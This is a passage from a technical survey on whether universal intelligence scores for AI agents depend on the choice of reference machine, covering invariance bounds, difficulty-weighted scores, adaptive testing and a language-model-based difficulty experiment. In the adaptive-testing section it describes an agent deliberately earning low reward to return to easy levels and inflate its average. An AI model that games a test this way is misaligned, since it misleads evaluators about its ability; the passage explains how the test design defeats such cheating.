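Hibbard, like Leike and Hutter, built reference machines specifically to reverse the ranking. A defender of the universal intelligence score can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and that ordinary machines would rank agents in much the same order. To support this reply, the defender needs either a guarantee that ordinary machines produce similar rankings or a principle for telling natural machines from contrived ones.

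### What the invariance theorem guarantees

If switching reference machines changes each environment's complexity by at most c bits, it changes each weight, and so each agent's score, by a factor of at most 2^c. One agent's score must therefore be more than 2^(2c) times another's, or about a million times for c = 10, for us to be sure from the scores alone that the switch won't reverse their order.

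Scores are rarely that far apart, because some environments give every agent full reward. If the simplest of these has a complexity of h bits, every agent scores at least 2^(−h). No score exceeds 1, so no agent can score more than 2^h times as much as another. In a language with eight equally likely symbols, for example, a six-symbol program takes 18 bits. If such a program can give every agent full reward, scores can differ by a factor of at most 2^18, or 262,144. Once the machines differ by nine bits, no gap between two agents' scores is large enough to guarantee that both machines rank them in the same order.

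Comparing one agent's gains with its losses gives a better guarantee because it leaves out the rewards that both agents get. In the example with two buttons, the learner's score is 1.18 times that of the agent that always presses A. This ratio guarantees that their order stays the same if the languages differ by up to about a tenth of a bit, while comparing gains with losses guarantees it for up to a whole bit. Ordinary programming languages can differ by far more. If an interpreter for one language takes 100 characters in another, at eight bits each, the theorem allows a difference of up to 800 bits. Two such languages may agree much more closely on short programs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

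In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out that the theorem is more useful for complexities than for weights. Ten extra bits hardly matter for an object with a complexity of a million bits but matter a great deal for one of 15 bits, and he observes that objects of low complexity carry most of the weight. The exact share depends on the machine, but ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024 at any level of complexity. He adds that a universal distribution can approximate any computable distribution arbitrarily closely. He therefore calls the weighting formula a "metadefinition" that leads to virtually any performance measure, depending on the choice of machine.

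### Small machines and similar machines

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's state-symbol complexity, which depends on its number of internal states and tape symbols. They wrote that the order of their sample agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they gave no calculation. Legg and Veness's experiment used only one language, so it doesn't settle whether the order depends on the choice of machine.

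Limiting the number of states and symbols would leave a finite list of machines, but it wouldn't determine which one to use. It also wouldn't settle how to encode actions. Encoding button A as 0 rather than 1 doesn't change the machine's number of states or symbols, but it can change which button has the simpler environment, and therefore the rank of an agent that always presses A. Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition for actions would prevent this.

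Some experimental evidence suggests that natural machines resemble each other. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) describes a method that runs trillions of small Turing machines, discards those that never halt, and counts how often the others print each string. Strings that appear often count as simple. Models of computation that seem very different gave similar distributions for the most frequent strings. This suggests that the choice of model may matter less in practice than in theory, as long as nobody designs the model to skew the results.

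*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) reports the same pattern for models that differ in computing power as well as in language. It ranked strings by frequency and compared the ranks with those from Turing machines with five states and two symbols. This is the best support for the claim that only contrived machines disagree, but machines that rank environments similarly can still rank agents differently. Lowering the weight of the environment that rewards B from 1/8 to 1/40 leaves it ranked between the environment that rewards A and the hard task, but the learner's score falls to 0.4975, below the 0.5 of the agent that always presses A. The experiments also concern printed strings, whereas an environment has to respond to actions.

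*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* reduces the choice of a reference machine to the choice of an encoding. The two choices are equivalent because a universal machine reads a code for another machine and then imitates that machine. Two universal machines that use the same codes therefore always produce the same outputs, even if they work differently inside. It is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but that argument still has to be made, and several encodings may seem equally natural.

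### Müller's random walk

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to derive the natural machines from mathematics alone. He begins with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer fed random bits prints this string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller defines a second computer, much like Hibbard's machine, that prints the string if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs the ordinary computer on the remaining bits. This computer prints the string with probability greater than one half. The first probability seems the better answer, and Müller wanted a formal reason for preferring it.

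Müller's idea was that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The second computer can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs the whole string of a million bits to emulate the second. Müller turned this difference into a random walk among universal computers. Each step feeds the current computer a bit and moves to the computer that results, which behaves in a new way from then on. A coin toss chooses the bit, unless one of the two bits would lead to a computer that isn't universal. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, each computer's frequency could serve as its weight. A contrived computer would have a tiny weight because the walk would rarely reach it.

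Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs an endless chain of them in which the first computer reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If a computer reads only 0s, the walk returns to an ordinary universal computer; otherwise it moves to the next one in the chain. The probability of moving on is 1/2 at the first computer, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.29, so the walk has at least that chance of following the chain forever. The long-run frequency of every computer is therefore zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each computer in it mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

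Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies. In one of Müller's examples, every computer in the set starts to emulate the same universal computer whenever a chosen string of bits appears in the input. If the string is four bits long, the walk spends at least a sixteenth of its time at that universal computer. But somebody has to choose the string and the universal computer, and other choices give other weights.

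Müller also found a more general obstacle. Renaming the output strings of every computer by any computable rule, such as swapping every 0 with a 1, does not change how the computers emulate one another. The walk therefore provides no reason to prefer either the original computers or the renamed ones. All possible names cannot have equal weight either, because each string would then have the same probability as infinitely many others, and that probability would have to be zero.

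Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One description might list the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might do the reverse. Both describe the same gas, but the shortest programs for the two descriptions can differ in length. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this ambiguity and must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he argues for the wider conclusion from the role of renaming. This is a strong argument against deriving a unique machine from the structure of computation, but it doesn't rule out choosing one for other reasons.

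### Short compilers

Leike and Hutter discuss another test for a natural machine, which requires a short compiler: a few extra bits at the start of a program that let one machine run programs written for another. Hutter had suggested in 2005 that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on some reference machine. One can also require a short compiler in the opposite direction. The length of one compiler then limits how much an environment's weight can fall when one machine replaces the other, and the length of the second limits how much it can rise.

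The table compares each of four contrived machines with the machine it was made from. The last two rows use Leike and Hutter's upper bounds.

| Contrived machine | Extra bits to run the original on it | Extra bits to run it on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's second computer | 1 | About a million |
| Hibbard's machine, with n = 10 | 11 | Roughly the length of the favoured environment's program |
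| Indifference prior, lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Descriptions of the original machine and of the number 1,000, plus a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, ε = 0.01 | 7 | Descriptions of the original machine, the favoured policy and ε, plus a constant |

A limit of 100 bits in both directions would exclude Müller's computer and the machine for the indifference prior, but it might not exclude the machine for the dogmatic prior. The 7 in the first column is −log₂ ε, rounded up. (The mixture in the proof gives the original a weight of ε/2, which makes it 8 bits.) In the other direction, the compiler's length depends on how complex the favoured policy is. A policy that does nothing has a very short program, so a machine that makes AIXI do nothing can have fairly short compilers both ways. The test is therefore better at excluding machines that favour elaborate policies than machines that favour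 trivial ones.

Leike and Hutter point out a more basic problem, which is that a compiler is short only relative to some other machine, so the test still requires choosing that other machine. If someone chose the dogmatic machine, it would pass easily, since it needs no extra bits to run its own programs.

### Averaging over machines

Another possibility is to average over all universal machines. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) does this for sequence prediction by giving every universal machine a positive weight and adding up their weighted predictions. He proves that the result always matches the predictions of some single universal machine, and that such an average can produce any single universal machine's predictions.

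Averaging over machines therefore doesn't exclude any of them, and the same problem arises with agents. If an average gives a weight of 0.999 to a machine rigged against AIXI and divides the rest among all other machines, its scores will be within 0.001 of those on the rigged machine, so choosing the weights gives someone as much influence as choosing a single machine.

Young's method does have an advantage in prediction, because the machines' weights can change as data come in. As the dataset grows, the method's average excess error compared with the true source of the data approaches zero. An examiner could similarly use data to weight environments, but would first have to decide which data to use.

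*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which studies interacting agents, follows the usual practice of proving results for every machine. It removes an arbitrary choice of prior beliefs, but acknowledges that an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding takes its place. Its main theorem on the subject therefore covers every machine and encoding, and shows that the prior always includes universes in which the agent and its environment share as much structure as one likes.

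*Realism about the external world* applies this standard to a whole theory by counting only the predictions that are the same for every universal machine. A ranking of agents can't meet this standard. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hibbard's method can therefore reverse any strict order between two agents.

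### Simplicity relative to what an observer knows

Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to an observer's information, so they don't look for a machine that is natural for everyone. They give a universal computer a second input tape containing this information, which could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program can then download a language, a library or a dataset by giving its address, and only the address adds to the program's length.

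This makes the original computer less important. If the observer has access to a more suitable one, its interpreter is already somewhere in q, and a short program can find and run it. The arrangement of q matters a lot, though, because an interpreter with a shorter address has more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues make a related point about the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. Directions to a book there would be as complex as its text, unless some books had a special place in the library. An examiner could rig the weights by rearranging q, but Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that q is not a free choice, since it describes what the observer actually has.

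Their main theorem concerns regret, which is how much more one predictor loses than another on the same data. If x is the data and p is the program of a rival predictor, then

loss of the universal predictor with q − loss of the rival ≤ information about x in p that is not in q + a constant

The information term is how many bits access to p takes off the complexity of x for someone who already has q. Suppose x is 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's program contains a copy of them. The rival can then win by about 1,000 bits, but nobody could have written its program without seeing the tosses. If the rival instead uses an endless supply of unrelated random bits, its program is infinitely long, but almost none of it is information about x. The theorem still limits this rival's advantage, while a bound based on program length would be useless.

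An observer therefore has good reason to base predictions on q, but using q to weight environments would change what earns a high score on a test. Writing out the rules of chess takes many bits on a bare machine, but someone with access to the web could perhaps specify them with a short address. Chess would then have far more weight, and Deep Blue might rank higher.

The regret theorem does not justify such a ranking, because a difference of a few bits, which is negligible for prediction, can change the order of two agents. With ε = 0.01, replacing an ordinary mixture with the dogmatic one adds at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's total loss, however long the sequence. In the earlier example of the dogmatic prior, the same replacement reduced the score of an AIXI built on the original mixture from 0.800 to 0.004.

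Another difficulty is that the theorem allows a predictor to recover from a poor start, whereas the initial weights fully determine an agent's universal intelligence score. A score based on q does have a clear meaning if q determines an observer's credences, because it is then the reward that observer should expect from the agent. But two observers with different information can disagree without either being mistaken. Ebtekar and colleagues mention agents such as AIXI only as a possible application, and don't claim to prove anything about ranking them.

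### A relative score as a coarse scale

Even if the score depends on the machine, it may still separate agents that are very far apart. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI. Genewein and colleagues use the score this way in their June 2026 report, where they place three levels on a continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest, and AIXI is the theoretical endpoint.

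Genewein and colleagues make ASI more concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They argue that they don't need an exact score at which AGI or ASI begins, only a significant difference in score between the two. They add that they use the score to ground an informal idea and that this use is "not literal".

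They also accept that the choice of machine may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. As one remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. For similar reasons, they warn against comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has been given no data. The right comparison is with an AIXI that has been given the same training data. Giving AIXI that data has much the same effect as changing its reference machine, because it raises AIXI's credence in environments that fit the data.

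This use of the score avoids many of the problems with close comparisons, such as deciding whether a learner at 0.588 is more intelligent than a fixed policy at 0.500. But Genewein and colleagues assume that AGI and ASI differ significantly in score without calculating the difference. The tasks that distinguish a median human from a large group of experts probably have long programs, so each would have very little weight on a bare machine. If both systems quickly master the simple environments, their scores could be almost equal despite an enormous difference in ability.

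Genewein and colleagues discuss giving more weight to tasks of human interest, which would widen the gap. They note that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they also consider only making those tasks less probable. The order of AGI and ASI would then be fairly secure. By definition, an ASI does better on virtually all tasks of human interest, so it would rank higher unless the few exceptions had a great deal of weight. Equal weights on the same tasks would give the same order, so the stability of the coarse scale comes from the large difference in ability and doesn't depend on favouring simple environments.

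## Weighting environments by difficulty instead of complexity

Equal weights can also apply to levels of difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2015. He disputed the view that Legg and Hutter's score extends his C-test to interactive environments. In the C-test, a task and its solution have the same complexity, but in an interactive environment they can differ. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by the complexity of the task, because they applied Occam's razor to hypotheses, while Hernández-Orallo based difficulty on the complexity of the solution. He had some evidence that solution complexity tracks difficulty. In early trials of the C-test, people did worse on items with a higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ scores.

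### The shortest acceptable policy

The solution to an environment could be the best sequence of actions or the policy that chooses them. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) explains why he prefers the policy. Suppose an environment displays random bits and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The best sequence of actions is as random as the bits, so it has no short description. But the task is easy, because a very short program can copy each bit.

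Insisting on the best policy would also be too strict. In an illustration by Hernández-Orallo, the best policy has a complexity of 30 bits, but one of 14 bits earns almost as much. He therefore allows a tolerance, ε. A policy is ε-acceptable in an environment if its value there is at least 1 − ε, so with a tolerance of 0.1 it has to earn at least 0.9. The difficulty of an environment is the length of its shortest acceptable policy:

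D(μ) = min { L(π) : V(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε }

L(π) is the length in bits of the program for π. Since V is an expected value, an acceptable policy may still fail on some attempts.

In an action-insensitive environment, either all policies are acceptable or none are, so its difficulty is either the minimum or infinite. If the environment always gives full reward, every policy is acceptable, including the shortest, so the difficulty is 1 bit. If it never gives any reward, no policy is acceptable, so the difficulty is infinite and the environment appears at no finite level.

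The levels in between therefore contain only environments where actions matter, without a separate filter. The definition also keeps some environments that the reward-sensitivity filter excluded, such as draughts and the banknote game with the gun. Their dead ends don't exclude them as long as some policy earns enough.

Difficulty can't exceed an environment's complexity by much, since an agent can work out what to do from the environment's program. Hernández-Orallo proves this for deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps, t. The agent needs K(μ) bits to describe the environment, K(t) bits for the number of steps and a constant number of bits for a procedure that searches all possible sequences of actions for the best one.

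### Three weighting schemes

Hernández-Orallo compares three ways of combining results. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an environment's weight depends only on its complexity. In the scheme he prefers, the examiner first gives each level of difficulty h a weight w(h), then divides it among the environments at that level according to their simplicity. The score is

Ψ(π) = Σ_h w(h) · (1/ν(h)) · Σ_{μ: D(μ) = h} 2^(−K(μ)) · A(π, μ)

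A(π, μ) is 1 if the policy is acceptable in the environment and 0 otherwise. The normalising term ν(h) is the total simplicity weight of all environments at level h, so dividing by it makes the weights within that level add up to 1. If the environments at level 100 have a combined simplicity weight of 1/10,000 and w(100) is 1, each of them counts 10,000 times as much as it did before.

Within a difficulty level, each extra bit of complexity still halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. Equal weights aren't possible, because a level can contain infinitely many environments. For example, infinitely many environments always give full reward and differ only in the pictures they display.

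There are only finitely many policies of a given length, however, so in the third scheme the examiner picks a policy of length h, with equal probability for each, and then uses simplicity weights to pick an environment in which that policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo considers this useful mainly when examiners build a test by generating policies and environments together.

His formula for this scheme gives every agent an infinite total when all difficulty levels have equal weight. An environment that always gives full reward accepts every policy, so it can appear at every level, where it adds at least a fixed amount to every agent's result. To avoid this, an examiner would have to discard any environment in which a shorter policy is also acceptable.

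### Why the sum stays finite

Under the preferred scheme, a policy scores zero at difficulties above its own length. If a policy with an 80-bit program is acceptable in an environment, the shortest acceptable policy there is at most 80 bits long, so the environment's difficulty is at most 80. The policy is therefore not acceptable in any environment with a difficulty above 80, and A is 0 there.

The examiner can therefore give every level a weight of 1. Each level contributes at most 1, so the total is at most L(π), or 80 in this case. An agent that masters every level up to 100 scores twice as much as one that masters every level up to 50. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum level of 200 would be more than enough in practice, because finding a 200-bit policy without prior knowledge is so hard. The proof doesn't cover AIXI, which has no program and so no finite length.

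The earlier two-button example shows how weighting by difficulty affects a ranking. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, "always press A" and "always press B" have equally long programs, and the hard task is the only environment at its difficulty level. The action-insensitive environments, which give an average reward of 1/2, have no acceptable policy and drop out. The environment that rewards A had twice the weight of the one that rewards B, so they now have 2/3 and 1/3 of the weight at their difficulty level.

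| Agent | Button tasks | Hard task | Score | Score if A and B swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under simplicity weighting, the agent that always presses A ranked above the specialist, and swapping the weights dropped it below random play. Under this proposal, it ranks third whether or not the weights are swapped. The learner no longer benefits from reacting slightly faster on the button tasks, because its score of 0.9 is already acceptable. The proposal therefore answers the objection that trivial tasks outweigh demanding ones, at least in this example.

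But the tolerance is another technical choice that can change the order of agents. With a tolerance of 0.05, the learner's 0.9 is no longer acceptable, so the learner drops from joint first to joint last, behind the agent that always presses A. Hernández-Orallo considers the exact tolerance unimportant and suggests that one fixed threshold, such as 0.5, would be enough. He argues that for any environment there is another that differs only in how it converts performance into reward. But the second environment generally has a different complexity, and so a different weight.

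### Agent response curves

An agent response curve plots an agent's result at each level of difficulty. Psychologists use a similar curve for test questions to show how the chance of a correct answer rises with a person's ability. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of people whose ability they know from other tests, which is somewhat circular. Hernández-Orallo wants to calculate difficulty from the task itself.

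Two agents' curves can cross. In the following example, a careful agent solves nearly all easy tasks and few hard ones, while an erratic agent fails some easy tasks but solves more of the hard ones.

| Levels | Careful agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6–10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 11–15 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 16–20 | 0 | 0.2 |

On levels 1 to 10, the careful agent averages 0.90 and the erratic agent 0.65. On levels 11 to 20, the erratic agent leads, 0.35 to 0.10. Both average 0.50 over all 20 levels, but if the test ended at level 15, the careful agent would lead by 10 points to 9.

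The weights of the levels matter just as much. If each level has half the weight of the one before, the careful agent averages 0.99 and the erratic one 0.70. The original C-test formula also allowed weights that increase with difficulty. If each level's weight is proportional to its number, the erratic agent leads, with an average of 0.40 to the careful agent's 0.29.

Hernández-Orallo accepts that whether failing easy tasks or excelling at hard ones matters more depends on what an examiner wants to know. His intuition is that hard levels should count at least as much as easy ones. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the definition of difficulty. Two agents keep the same order under all level weights only if one agent's curve is never below the other's.

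### Long searches and short programs

Program length is a poor guide to how much thinking a task requires. A program of a few thousand bits could contain the rules of chess and search every line of play to the end. It would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. A lock that allows one attempt at an arbitrary 100,000-bit password takes no thought to open once an agent has the password, yet it is far more difficult than perfect chess if difficulty is measured by program length alone.

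Password locks can also take up much of the weight at high difficulty levels. An environment with a random h-bit password has a complexity only slightly above h bits, which is close to the minimum for an environment that difficult. Almost no agent opens such a lock, so these environments lower every agent's response curve by nearly the same amount and leave less room for agents to differ.

A general learner narrows the range of difficulties from the other end. Suppose a 10,000-bit program can learn to do acceptably well in a huge variety of environments, given enough computing time. Then all of these environments have a difficulty of at most 10,000 bits, however complex they are and however much computation they demand. The only environments above that level are ones where the learner can't do acceptably well, often because they require information that nobody could acquire in time.

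Hernández-Orallo considers counting computing steps as well, as the original C-test did. This adds the base-2 logarithm of a policy's expected number of steps to its length, and the difficulty of an environment is the lowest such sum for any acceptable policy. The measure comes from Levin search, Leonid Levin's method of trying all programs with ever larger time limits. Levin search takes roughly 2^L × S steps in total to find a program of L bits that runs for S steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is L + log₂ S. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) therefore defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps required.

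For example, suppose a 1,000-bit learner masters an environment in 2^300 steps, while a specialised 1,200-bit policy needs only 2^20. Adding each policy's length to the base-2 logarithm of its steps gives 1,300 for the learner and 1,220 for the specialised policy. If no other policy has a lower total, the difficulty is 1,220, rather than the 1,000 given by length alone. Counting steps also makes perfect chess more difficult if every short policy for it needs an enormous search.

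But with this repair, the sum is no longer guaranteed to be finite. The number of steps depends on the environment, so a short policy can be acceptable in harder and harder environments by computing for longer and longer, and can then score points at infinitely many levels. An examiner could keep the sum finite by letting the weights of the levels shrink or by testing only a limited range of levels, but would have to choose the weights or the range. Limiting the number of steps also guarantees a finite sum. If no policy may take more than 2^40 steps, a 1,000-bit policy scores nothing above level 1,040. However, difficulty then depends on the limit chosen.

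Chance makes the search take longer, because one successful attempt doesn't prove that a policy is acceptable. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) proposes continuing the search until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. If each trial either succeeds or fails and the threshold is a success rate of 0.9, it takes roughly 500 trials to show with 95 percent confidence that a policy with a success rate of 0.92 is good enough. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* also points out that the search may not be able to abandon a trial halfway, and that memories of earlier trials can help it. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how the search is organised.

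### The reference machine and the cost of calculation

The difficulty-weighted score still depends on the reference machine, which determines both the weights of environments within each level and the lengths of policies. For example, on a machine that runs a strong chess program in response to a single bit, chess has a difficulty of 1 if that program plays acceptably well.

Smaller differences can also change the ranking. If "always press B" needs one more symbol than "always press A", the two button tasks are at separate levels. The agent that always presses A then scores a full point at the level for A and catches up with the specialist at 1, while the learner moves ahead of both with 2.

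Giving the levels equal weights limits the damage from a machine like Hibbard's. The environment he favours can take nearly all the weight of its own level but can't affect the weight of any other level. Somebody would have to favour an environment at each of many levels to control the whole score. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the machine can still concentrate weight on small environments within a level, but observes that trivial or meaningless ones usually have very low or infinite difficulty.

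Difficulty is also incomputable when it depends on length alone, for the same reason as Kolmogorov complexity. Even when it also depends on the number of steps, the search can be impractical. Legg and Veness noted that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program in the C-test had required running over two trillion programs.

Hernández-Orallo replies that examiners can do this work in advance. He would rather use a lot of computation on a few informative tasks than give every agent thousands of useless ones. Psychologists likewise discard questions whose difficulty is uncertain. This is a good defence of the method for constructing tests, but it doesn't help to calculate a score over all environments.

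### Estimating difficulty from a sample of policies

Hernández-Orallo had earlier proposed a more practical estimate, which he developed further in *On environment difficulty and discriminating power*. The examiner draws policies at random, with simpler ones more likely, and estimates how many draws are needed for at least an even chance of finding one whose reward is close enough to the maximum. The difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

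If only one 30-bit policy is good enough, each draw has a probability of about 2^(−30) of producing it, so the difficulty is about 30, which is also the length of the shortest acceptable policy. If 1,000 policies of that length are good enough, the probability is about 1,000 times higher and the difficulty drops to about 20. This estimate therefore depends less than the shortest policy's length does on whether the language has an unusually short program for one solution.

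To test the idea, Hernández-Orallo used a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, which all change together according to a fixed rule. The agent occupies one cell, sees that cell and its neighbours, and can move or change the cell's contents. It earns more reward when more nearby cells contain 1s. He ran 2,000 policies in these environments for 300 steps each. Of these policies, 100 acted at random, and the rest were programs of up to 20 instructions, written in a language with only six kinds of instruction in which every program finishes.

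The policies' rewards show how hard it is to find a good policy in an environment and whether the environment distinguishes between policies. This answers the objection that complexity reveals neither. But an arbitrary language with six instructions replaces the reference machine, and the estimates apply only to policies that this language can express. The estimates also depend on how the examiner runs the policies. If one policy changes all the 1s to 0s and the next has to continue from there, the next can score badly even if it is good. Resetting the environment before each policy avoids this, but real agents often don't get a fresh start.

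### Adaptive testing

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their 2010 test so that the examiner wouldn't have to choose between simple and complex environments in advance. The test starts with the simplest environments and allows only a microsecond in the first one. After each environment it increases the time by half, and it changes the level of complexity, ξ, according to the agent's average reward r, which ranges from −1 to 1:

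new ξ = ξ · (1 + r/2)

An agent that earns 0.8 at level 10 moves up to level 14. If it then earns −0.4, it drops to level 11.2. After 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total, the agent has more than a second in each environment. Slow agents therefore get time to act even if the examiner doesn't know their speed beforehand. The examiner can stop the test at any point, and the score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

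The size of each step discourages cheating. If the level rose or fell by a fixed amount, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, deliberately earn slightly less than 0 in the next to return to the easy level, and average about 0.5 by repeating this. Under the formula, a reward of 1 raises the level by half, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to bring it back down, so the cycle averages only 1/6.

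The test answers the objection that trivial environments dominate the score, because a successful agent soon moves past them. It also weakens Hibbard's construction, because it never uses the same environment twice, so a favoured environment with a one-bit program counts in only one round. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the result to depend less on the reference machine the longer the test lasts. They don't prove this, and the choice of machine can still affect which environments appear at every level.

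A more serious weakness is that the level measures an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. The level is the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time, so a higher level doesn't guarantee a harder task.

Using the average reward as the score also loses information. Suppose one agent earns positive rewards up to level 10 and another up to level 100, and neither earns anything beyond that. Each agent climbs until it stops earning, so both averages approach zero as the test continues. The levels reached would separate the two agents, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat those only as additional information. They expect able agents to keep earning at high levels, because complex environments contain many simple patterns. They leave open whether the average stays above zero in the long run.

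### A language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) returns to sequences and uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are descriptions in English, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". A description takes fewer bits when the model assigns its words higher probability.

Suppose an item begins H, H, L, B, B, C. These are the first letters of the symbols for the first six chemical elements, but they could also be a loop that starts again with H. The item needs more letters until no other description of similar length fits the visible letters but predicts a different continuation. The reference model then receives the visible letters with various hints, such as "chemical elements". The difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that leads the model to the right continuation, plus the logarithm of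 the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes on the way. If the model needs no hint, the difficulty is just that logarithm.

This definition makes difficulty depend on what the reference model has already learned, much as Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to an observer's information. A list of English monarchs is long, but a model trained on text about them can continue it given only its first few words.

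In the experiment, another language model invented 151 items and searched for simpler descriptions and rivals. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, is small by current standards. With this model, 71 items had no close rival, and the model could continue 51 of those correctly when given a hint. Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence. Hernández-Orallo found a correlation of −0.79 between an item's difficulty and the models' success on it. Leaving the number of tokens out of the difficulty measure gave −0.78, so counting computation hardly mattered here.

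He also estimated each model's ability as the difficulty at which it would answer half the items correctly. For the ten models that the research group Epoch AI also rates, this estimate correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's index of general capability. The hardest items reached 380 bits, while the fitted success rate of the strongest examinee, GPT-5.6-sol, fell to one third at 190 bits. A weak reference model can therefore be used to measure the difficulty of tasks that much stronger models usually fail. However, few items were at the top of the range, and a better search might find hints that take fewer bits for some of them.

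Hernández-Orallo also repeated the analysis with two other models, which directly tests how far a ranking depends on the reference machine. The table gives, for each of six examinees, the difficulty in bits at which the fitted success rate fell to one third.

| Examinee | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 190 | 283 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 182 | 266 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 244 | 162 |
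| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 238 | 174 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 153 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 160 | 125 |

The numbers change a lot, partly because many hints that work for Qwen3-14B don't work for the smaller Qwen3-8B, which makes items look harder. The Qwen3-8B figures above 190 are also extrapolations, because its hardest item was at 190. The order is much more stable. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 rank first and second among all twelve examinees with every reference model, and large gaps remain, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite change places. This is encouraging for the stability test, although all three reference models learned largely from human text and two belong to the same family.

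This proposal gives the most practical answer here to the objection that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. People have a reason to care about what is simple in human language, but not about what is simple for a bare Turing machine. Relying on human language makes the test less general, though, since Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and draw mainly on Western culture. An agent that had never encountered the periodic table would fail the item about chemical elements, however well it reasoned.

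The test also contains only sequences, so it doesn't measure how well an agent explores, plans or avoids irreversible mistakes. Hernández-Orallo suggests using small games next and calculating each game's difficulty from its solution rather than its description.

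## Cut-offs, chosen distributions and rankings without weights

Weighting by difficulty is one way to change which environments determine the score. An examiner can also leave out the troublesome environments, choose weights that suit a particular world, or compare agents without weights.

### Limits on program length

Hibbard revised his measure after proving that equal weights can make all agents tie. In the new version, the examiner writes environments in an ordinary programming language and sets a minimum and maximum program length. Programs have a fixed amount of memory and cannot use recursion, so each is still a finite-state machine.

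The lower limit is meant to stop a handful of tiny environments from deciding the score, but whether it works depends on what the examiner counts. Suppose a language has eight symbols and ignores everything after a stop instruction, and the examiner gives equal weight to all programs of exactly 100 symbols. A six-symbol program that rewards pressing button A and ends with the stop instruction is too short to qualify. But any 94 symbols can follow it without changing what it does, so one in 8^6 of the permitted programs, or 2^(−18), defines the same environment. Simplicity weighting would give the original program the same weight, because six symbols take 18 bits.

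Hibbard noticed that his earlier finite-state version also counted many machines with identical behaviour separately, which implicitly weights each behaviour by the number of machines that produce it. An examiner could instead count each behaviour once and admit only those whose shortest program is long enough. With finite memory this is possible in principle, but comparing the behaviour of all the programs would take an enormous amount of computation.

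Hibbard doesn't suggest values for the limits. He cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which makes it a machine with at most 2^(10^90) states. This supports using a finite set of environments, but a limit that high excludes nothing anyone could test. A lower limit needs another justification, because changing the limit can change how agents rank. If all programs up to the length limit have equal weight in an eight-symbol language, about seven-eighths of the total weight goes to programs of the maximum length.

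The choice of language matters just as much. A designer could add a single symbol that runs a favoured environment and ignores the rest of the program, and one program in eight would then define that environment. Hibbard relies on the language being ordinary, and he wants it to be numerical. If pushing a lever with a force of 2.0 earns 0.50 and a force of 2.2 earns 0.54, an agent can guess that 2.1 will earn about 0.52. If the actions were unrelated symbols, the agent could not use the results of two to predict the result of a third.

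Hibbard accepts that arithmetic instructions skew the test towards environments like the physical world. This skew helps agents that can estimate between known values and gives less credit for skill with arbitrary symbols. He concludes that a measure's usefulness depends on how its weights abstract from our world, so his cut-offs rest on resemblance to it.

### Weights that resemble the world

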